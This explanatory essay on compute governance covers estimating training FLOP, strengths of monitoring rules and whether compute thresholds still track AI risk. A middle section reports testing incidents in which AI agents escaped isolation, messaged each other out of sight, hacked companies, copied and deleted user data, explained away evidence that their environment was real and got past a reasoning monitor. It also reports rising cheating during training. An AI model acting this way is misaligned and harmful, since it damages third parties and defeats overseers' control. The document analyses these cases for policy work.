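# Compute governance in practice: when AI training runs need monitoring, and whether it will happen

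## What is compute governance, and what does monitoring a training run mean?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and computation it needs. "Compute" means both the calculations that train or run an AI system and the hardware that performs them. A government might keep a register of advanced chips, require companies to report how much computation went into a new model, or forbid training above a certain size without a licence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the idea. Nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes wrote it, and they did not agree on which of these measures would be desirable.

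The technical inputs to AI are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that sit in a building and draw power, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's at the same time.

### What a training run is

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training software measures how wrong the prediction was and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. A training run repeats this process over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months, on many chips.

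Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. In their example, an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

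For ordinary language models a short formula gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chips do per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and for those models the formula counts only the active parameters. Regulators also have to decide whether to include the computation spent on later refinement of the model. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, while the preamble to the EU's AI Act includes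 it.

Meta's Llama 3 makes a good worked example because the company published so much about it. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The paper reports that Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s, each performing around 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed. Chips in a large cluster run below their rated speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Dividing the total number of operations by the actual speed gives 9.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 26 million chip-hours. With 16,000 chips, that takes about 69 days.

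A training run's compute can therefore be estimated in two ways, by multiplying parameters by tokens or by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and useful speed. If a developer's account of the run is honest, the two estimates should roughly agree. Much of what an auditor could do with the developer's records is a version of this comparison.

A single H100 would have needed 3,000 years to train Llama 3, and a thousand of them would have needed three years. No company will wait that long, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a rival who started later with better ones would finish first. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that the longest run worth doing is about nine months. To train Llama 3 in that time, Meta would have needed at least 4,000 H100s. It could not have spread them freely across different sites,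 because under its training method the chips synchronise after every step and so need very fast links; the cluster it used was in one building.

The largest training runs have since grown much larger. GPT-4 took around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked figures repeated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The highest estimate is now for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times the Llama 3 figure. OpenAI vice president Aidan Clark said that the company used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas for Astra's pre-training, the main stage of training and the one that uses the most data, as Lü Qian (2026) reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At Llama 3's speed per chip, 100,000 chips would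 need nine months for a run of that size. Newer chips are faster, so OpenAI probably needed less time.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can be governed because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few suppliers make it. All four claims are reasonably accurate, though each has a limitation that matters for monitoring.

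Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking, and the buildings that house such clusters show up on satellite images. An owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site, at extra expense. The larger difficulty is telling what the chips are doing. A satellite image of a data centre is good evidence that someone could train a frontier model there, but weak evidence that anyone is doing so. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (the unit converts any mix of AI chips into the number of H100s with the same total speed). That capacity could do all of Llama 3's training in about fifteen hours. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers and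 half to research and development, and in 2024 most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. Anyone who wants to use chips must buy or rent them, and the owner can refuse or cut off their access. Information is harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

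Compute is also easy to quantify for a developer, which can calculate it from its own logs and its chips' published speeds. It is much harder for outsiders. About half of the models that Epoch classes as notable have no compute figure, and many of those missing one are among the newest leading models. The notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* give the margins of error for Epoch's estimates as a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" figure, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. A "likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could mean anything from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26, a range that includes both the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 in a US executive order of 2023. This difference between what developers and outsiders can measure is an argument for giving a regulator access to developers' records.

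When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership matters for monitoring because it affects who has records of a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so when they train a model, another company usually has its own record of the chips and hours involved. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips, so the owner's records are not independent.

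### Monitoring, export controls and product rules

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives an early and detailed account of what monitoring would involve. Shavit imagines a verifier, such as a regulator or a foreign government, and a developer that wants to show it has followed the rules. The developer may gain from cheating, but will cheat only if it can still look compliant. Shavit asks what the verifier can demand that would expose a violation with high probability, without forcing the developer to hand over its model or data.

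Shavit lists several facts about a run that could be worth establishing: the total compute, features of the training data (such as whether it contains code for cyberattacks), the share of training done by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and the finished model's test scores. Most existing proposals begin with total compute, the most modest item on the list. An authority can't tell from total compute what a model is for because, as Shavit points out, training a model for medical research and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. In its minimal sense, monitoring a training run means that an authority learns that a large run is under way or has finished, who is conducting it and how big it is, and has some reason to believe this information.

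Two other kinds of policy are often called compute governance too, but serve a different purpose. One is export controls, which govern who may obtain chips. In October 2022, the United States barred sales of high-performance chips to China. The rule applied at the point of sale, so it did not restrict American companies training models at home or show the US government how Chinese companies used the chips they already had. Shavit suggests that the government restricted both harmful and harmless uses partly because it could not tell them apart, and that a trustworthy way of checking use might let two governments agree on something narrower. Shavit's own scheme needs a record of where every advanced chip has gone, since a developer with a secret stock could show inspectors only the chips used for harmless work. The same record would help enforce export controls by exposing smuggling.

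Rules on released products apply after training, and cover what a company may sell, what tests a model must pass first and who pays when it does harm. Most industries manage with such rules, so anyone who wants to regulate AI during training has to explain why they aren't enough for AI. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons. First, once a model exists, a copy can run on comparatively few chips, and a thief or a foreign state can run it where no regulator will notice. Second, some harms don't depend on a release. A model used only inside the company that made it might still help to design a pathogen, or escape through the company's network. The second reason looks stronger than it did in 2024, now that companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Training rules aren't sufficient either. Shavit concedes that monitoring large runs misses dangerous small models and can do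 nothing about weights (the file of trained parameters) that have already leaked.

### Four strengths of rule

"Monitoring" can mean anything from an online form to an inspector with the power to shut down a data centre. The table groups rules into four levels of strictness and shows what each would mean for a training run the size of Llama 3's (16,000 chips running for 69 days).

| Strength of rule | What the authority has | Illustration |
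|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The developer's word | The developer files a form stating 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and nobody checks it |
| Audited reporting | An independent party's check of the developer's reports against its records | An auditor compares the form with logs showing 26 million chip-hours |
| Technical verification | Evidence from chips, data centres or inspections that does not depend on trusting the developer | A meter on the power supply picks up the run, whether or not the developer filed a form |
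| Binding limit | An enforceable cap on compute, or the power to stop a run or a release | The law caps runs at 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must stop on about day 18 |

Heim and Koessler describe the EU's duty to notify the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, which is a form of self-reporting. Sastry and colleagues thought that reporting could assure a regulator that nobody was building an excessively risky system only if the reports were trustworthy and came with further measures, such as outside audits. Heim and Koessler note that cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without disclosing proprietary details, which makes audits more practical. Monitoring by power meter also looks feasible. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) caught at least 96% of unconcealed training runs in simulated meter data.

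*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can verify or enforce thresholds and reporting duties at all without seeing how chips are being used. That is a little too strong, because whistleblowers, leaks and penalties for false statements all put some pressure on companies to report honestly. But these work best on companies whose employees are willing to speak out and whose lawyers worry about penalties, and they would do little to reassure one government about another.

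The first three rows of the table differ in how good the authority's evidence is, while the last concerns what the authority may do, so the rows are not quite ranked from weakest to strongest. For example, a parliament could pass a strict cap on training compute but rely on companies to report their own totals. This law would look like the toughest of the four, but it would mainly constrain developers who report truthfully.

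### What counts as serious implementation

Any forecast of whether governments will monitor training needs a cutoff in that table for what counts as serious implementation. Here, it means at least audited reporting of large training runs, required by law and enforced in a country that hosts frontier developers (the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time).

In this definition, "audited" excludes forms that nobody checks. "Required by law" excludes voluntary arrangements that a company can leave. "Enforced" excludes a law whose duties have not taken effect, or whose regulator has no staff to read the audits. The definition includes a condition about the host country because a state with no frontier developers can demand paperwork from abroad but will struggle to reach the people and records behind it.

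The definition of monitoring can change a forecast more than any fact about politics or technology. Consider the question of whether governments will be monitoring large training runs by 2028. If notification counts, this already happens in Europe. If monitoring requires tamper-resistant evidence from chips in both the United States and China, most people would put the chance very low. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events could give answers eighty percentage points apart because they define monitoring differently.

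Audited reporting is a defensible threshold for serious implementation because it is the weakest rule that gives auditors a fair chance of discovering a false figure. It is still modest, since a country could meet it without ever stopping a training run. Some cases are also awkward to classify, most likely a law that requires auditors to check whether AI companies have followed their own safety policies. If those auditors never compare the reported compute with the logs, the law falls short of serious implementation, however demanding it is in other respects.

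## When does monitoring of training runs become necessary?

Audited reporting costs money and gives outsiders a view of commercial secrets, so a government needs a reason to prefer it to rules on finished products. The argument for it rests on four conditions:

1. Serious harm can arise while a developer is training a model or using it internally, before any release.
2. Outsiders can't rely on what developers choose to disclose.
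3. Rules on released products, liability and voluntary testing come too late.
4. The training runs that matter are few enough and large enough to watch.

Monitoring is necessary only if all four conditions hold. If harm only followed release, product rules would be enough. If developers' disclosures were complete, an authority could read them instead. If dangerous runs were small and numerous, monitoring would miss most of them. The events of 2026 provided evidence on each condition, and also raised the question of whether an authority should monitor compute at all or how models behave instead.

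### Break-ins during testing

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than customers' versions have, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents (copies of the model working through tasks on their own) got online, left messages for one another and searched other companies' systems for clues to the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The problems had started during training, when an agent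 left the first unauthorised message on 12 May and another reached the internet two weeks later.

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and in September it published a longer assessment that added a fourth case. An outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise covered it, and copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model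 broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. The fourth case involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic blamed the models' recklessness and their habit of explaining away evidence that their environment was real, and found no attempt to hide what they had done.

Other companies had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

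Monitoring compute would not have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. Each test run used a single copy of a model for between 10 and 34 hours, which is very little computing compared with a training run, and a regulator with an exact FLOP count for Mythos 5 would have learned nothing about the faulty connection. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. It also found that its new live monitors, which can block a model's actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. A different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. Isolation isn't a complete answer either, because in a separate incident described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given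 Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

Compute reporting would have helped slightly more in OpenAI's case, though indirectly. The research model was comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so its total training compute would not have stood out. But an authority could have learned from a register of training runs that OpenAI had a powerful model the public would never see, and could then have asked how the company was containing it.

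The incidents therefore show that the first condition is met for harm on the scale of a serious hack, but they don't show this for the catastrophes that most worry supporters of monitoring, such as an engineered pandemic or a model that permanently escapes human control.

### AI research inside the laboratories

The argument that AI could cause larger harm before release depends mainly on AI systems that do AI research. If models take over designing and training their successors, capabilities could rise quickly inside a company while outsiders still see only the older, released versions. The full version of this loop is called recursive self-improvement. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared defences, that people could lose oversight of the research, and that the company could gain great power over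 everyone who has only the public models.

Some of this work is already automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the staff. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But hours worked measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

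The best outside evidence on progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

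Some acceleration in AI R&D looks likely, but its size is uncertain, and nobody knows whether it will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that is a lot to infer from one company's scores. The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and the Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August.

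Compute figures are more relevant to automated AI research than to the break-ins, because AI systems that do research run on chips. If a company moved a large share of its computing from customers to internal research agents, an auditor with access to its records could see the shift. The auditor would learn much less from the total compute of a single training run, because the run could use the same number of FLOP whether people or a model came up with the ideas behind it.

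For this reason, some proposals focus on the research itself. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, published a blueprint that would have large developers file confidential quarterly disclosures on automated AI research. Developers would use metrics that an auditor can check, describe the state of human oversight, and report material changes within four business days. In October the group proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers. OpenAI supports the general idea and wants a requirement that it and other companies publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

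### How far disclosure can be trusted

A company can't disclose an incident until it notices it. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and the hacking tests resumed after some repairs. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July. Anthropic also missed evidence at first. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, overlooked the batch containing the fourth incident, and the company later widened the search to 481 million. It also withdrew its first explanation, that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour.

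Companies' public statements can leave out uncertainty that their private reports include. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version that METR was allowed to read was more hesitant, giving a central estimate of just under two times and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but it would have led readers to think Anthropic was further from a doubling than the private estimate suggested. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had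 been harsher on the previous report, from February, judging that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR could write these reviews only because Anthropic gave it access, and a company that grants access voluntarily sets the terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it cut nothing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was based on six days on site at OpenAI. Its remit excluded the earlier incidents during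 training, which are the part of the affair that matters most for monitoring training runs.

In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The record supports that request, although much of the damaging information came from the companies themselves. None of these cases involved a false compute figure, so they are better evidence for auditing models' conduct and companies' research than for auditing FLOP totals.

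### Product rules, liability and voluntary tests

A rule that applies when a company sells a model would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which was never for sale. Some of the legislation Congress considered in the autumn would have the same gap. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. A power to block releases can't stop a model from doing damage in a test before release. The duty of care might help, if its wording covered internal use.

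Liability gives a developer that expects to pay for damage a reason to isolate its tests, whether or not the model is for sale. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue. The Hugging Face break-in is close to an ideal case for liability, with an identifiable victim and a rich defendant, but the victim had gone public before OpenAI worked out whose models were responsible. A less capable or less candid developer might never have come forward. The threat of damages is also much weaker when the harm would exceed what the company can pay.

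The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, reviews some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as index.vn reports. Tests can miss severe misbehaviour, and Anthropic admits that its own pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. Testing can also be dangerous, since all the break-ins described above occurred during tests.

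One finding from OpenAI's records supports monitoring a training run while it is in progress. When the company reviewed a run that had contributed to the research model, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication between agents had risen as training went on, as had some complex forms of cheating. An inspector with access to those records in May or June might have seen the trend before the attack. The chance may not have been very good, since OpenAI had hindsight and improved monitoring tools when it found the trend, but a test of the finished product could not have shown the trend at all.

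The third condition therefore holds for models that stay inside a company. The missing rule could require isolation, live monitoring and prompt incident reports for internal models instead of regulating compute. That would have addressed the 2026 cases more directly.

### Few developers, many runs

Monitoring schemes generally cover only very large uses of compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) sets the threshold at thousands of AI chips used for several months, which excludes universities and almost all businesses. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a financial threshold instead, of at least $100 million a year spent on compute for training frontier models or $500 million in annual revenue from AI. Either threshold would cover fairly few companies.

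There are more training runs to track than companies conducting them. OpenAI began training several new research models in May and June alone, and its number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. A model can also become more capable after its main run, through later stages of training, improved software or extra computing at the time of use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends reviewing developers rather than individual models, largely for this reason. The fourth condition is safest when applied to developers. An authority could then ask a handful of companies to account for all their large-scale computing, without guessing in advance which run will be dangerous. This would not settle whether the size of a run is still a good guide to its risk.

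### How the aim changes the answer

How strict monitoring has to be depends on what a government wants to do with the information. If the aim is transparency, self-reporting is enough. Officials who want to know which companies are training very large models, and how much of the research is done by AI, can work with approximate figures. A false report would mislead them, but it wouldn't give a rival an immediate advantage, and penalties would deter some companies from lying.

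Pacing would require more monitoring. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The letter left the term vague. In the Institute for Progress's version, a government would specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers or making models safer. The scheme depends on how a company divides its compute, which outsiders can't see.

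OpenAI's figures show why the total is a poor guide. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, the model it was then preparing for release, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing devoted to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2% and made up about 85% of the loss. Let A be the original Astra share and B the rest:

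0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class work had therefore taken up about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. A meter on the whole cluster would have shown almost no change, although the company had cut its most sensitive work by more than half. Meters would detect a general halt more easily. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI shut down a service used for training, and its computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply. To check a targeted restriction, an auditor needs the company's own records of which chips worked on which model, and some way of catching mislabelled work. Self-reporting would be a weak check, because a company could relabel its research and continue it while competitors slowed down.

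A pause or a treaty needs evidence that doesn't depend on the developer or its government. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust others to do the same, since a state that held back alone could end up weaker. A verifier would have to establish that declared computing follows the rules and that no undeclared computing is happening in a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually do this with devices on or near the chips, backed by interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, but that a violator could probably get round the devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

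A government that may want a treaty in five years has reason to develop monitoring equipment now, even if it does not want to pause anything today. Anthropic has said that it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing AI development. Voluntary reports and unaudited forms would not be enough for such an approach.

### Objections

A sceptic could reasonably object that monitoring may lead to limits that delay useful technology, which would matter more than auditors' fees. More advanced AI could speed up economic growth and help to find new cures, and any delay would harm the people who would have benefited sooner. Reporting alone is cheap. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, which is very little for a company that spends at least $100 million a year on training. A full audit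 would cost more, and the Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI. The objection about delay is harder to answer. The institute replies that pacing would redirect chips to other useful work, and OpenAI's experience in August suggests that companies would find other uses for them. But if companies can simply switch to slightly different research, pacing may slow very little, and would then bring neither the harm of delay nor the intended benefit.

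Trade secrets are a more immediate worry for developers. An auditor's files might reveal how a company trains its models, and an office that held such files on every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies. Anthropic's redactions show that the company takes this danger seriously. Confidential reporting partly addresses the worry, since a regulator can read what the public and competitors can't, and total compute reveals less than data or code. But the most useful monitoring is also the most intrusive, because someone has to read agents' records to learn how they behaved. If this practice spread from internal tests to released products, those records would include customers' private conversations, which a compute total does not. Anyone who puts privacy first therefore has a reason to prefer monitoring compute, even though it would have done less about the break-ins.

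Some critics fear the state more than the companies. A government that could see and stop every large training run might favour friendly firms, punish unfriendly ones or take the best models for itself. This worry is plausible. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Supporters of monitoring can reply that secrecy also concentrates power, in the company that keeps its best model for itself. That reply is only half convincing, because a confidential report informs a government office but not the public. A better safeguard is to keep monitoring separate from enforcement. An independent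 auditor could check the figures and publish a summary without having any authority over the run.

Finally, many people think that rules on use, backed by liability, would be enough. For ordinary hacking, they are largely right. The models in the 2026 incidents did their damage in badly isolated tests. The need for isolation was clear without knowing how much compute had gone into training the models, and a court could make a careless developer pay. But someone also has to check compliance with rules on internal conduct, and an inspector first has to know which companies have such models. A register of large training runs would help with that. Liability is weakest against harms too large for any company to pay for. Neither approach would let a government check whether its own companies, or a rival state's, have slowed down when they said they would. A government therefore needs compute figures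 if it wants to be able to pace or pause development, though not if it only wants safer testing.

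## Is training compute still a good enough measure of risk?

A register of large training runs helps an authority find dangerous models only if those models come from large runs. That was a reasonable assumption when Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024. Researchers had found that a model's prediction error falls steadily as its training compute rises, a pattern they call a scaling law. A lower error usually means a more capable model. More capable models can do more harm in the wrong hands, and more people come to rely on them.

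Compute also had practical advantages over the alternatives. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas test scores require a trained model and user numbers aren't available until release. Counting methods differ a little, but the differences hardly matter when the largest runs grow several-fold every year. Training less to stay under a threshold usually produces a worse model, which makes this kind of evasion less attractive. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies.

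Heim and Koessler wanted compute thresholds only as a first filter. A developer that crossed one would notify the authority and test the model, and the results would help determine which precautions it had to take. The filter can still work if some harmless models exceed the threshold, but dangerous models below it are a bigger problem because nobody examines them. Such models have become more likely because of better algorithms, more training after the main run, more computation when people use a model, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

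### Better algorithms and data

With better algorithms and cleaner data, a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. Until recently, a common estimate was a three- to fourfold fall each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources for roughly that rate, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is around tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to the same capability. Its chip counts assume the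 speed that Meta got from its H100s when it trained Llama 3.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| No fall | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 |
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 8,000 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,600 |
| Tenfold | 10^24 FLOP | 320 |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 13 |

An owner would struggle to hide 32,000 H100s. But 320 draw about 0.4 megawatts and would fit unnoticed in an ordinary data centre, and a university department could own 13.

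The range is so wide because the data are poor. Many developers don't publish their training compute, and benchmarks go out of date quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier with less compute, and found yearly reductions of anywhere from 2 to 400 times. The median was about ten, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch gives an example of what can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which naively implies a 244-million-fold improvement in a year. At the high end of the serious estimates, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by giving the author's own weights to different capability levels. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit.)

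In small experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many efficiency gains grow with the size of the run. Most of the decade's measured progress came from the switch to the Transformer, which helps large models far more than small ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold total gain over ten years, but for a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP the gain may have been only 20-fold. If recent progress is similar, someone with a few hundred chips benefits less than the table implies. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of 10^26. Epoch also thinks that better data explains much of the recent progress, and a small developer could use that data too if it got hold of it.

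The compute needed for a given capability is falling, but the largest training runs keep growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. GPT-6 Astra's estimated total is 94 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, and it misses models that use less compute to reach the capabilities that once justified it.

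### Training after the main run

Most of the evidence for scaling laws concerns pre-training, but developers then refine the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler didn't count the compute used for this refinement, partly because it was small, usually about 1% of pre-training compute and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. But they also cited estimates that such refinements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so even then the compute they left out could matter much more than its size suggested.

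Training compute can be a misleading guide to capability, even among one company's models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on refining a smaller model. Ranking the two by compute would have put the weaker one first. The reversal did not last, since Astra's estimated training compute is the highest so far. On some science and mathematics tests, the first models trained to reason at length before answering did as well as older methods would have done with about ten times the compute.

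A company can also download another developer's finished model and refine it with a small amount of additional training. The company's own compute total stays low, although the resulting model builds on all the compute used to train the original. A monitor would need to know which model the company started from, and companies publish too little about their later training for outsiders to estimate how much compute it used.

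### Computation in use

A model can often do better on a hard problem by using more computation to answer it, either reasoning for longer or making many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers straight away, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason and retry. These numbers are illustrative, and the actual trade-off between computation in training and in answering varies by task. None of the training thresholds Ansari reviewed accounts for the computation a model uses to answer.

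*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that companies use about four times as much compute to run models as to train them, and expects the ratio to rise. The paper suggests approximating a model's capability as a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training compute and the compute used to run it. A regulator could calculate this sum for a given test, but it would have to set the weights first, and a user can increase the compute used at any time by letting the model run for longer.

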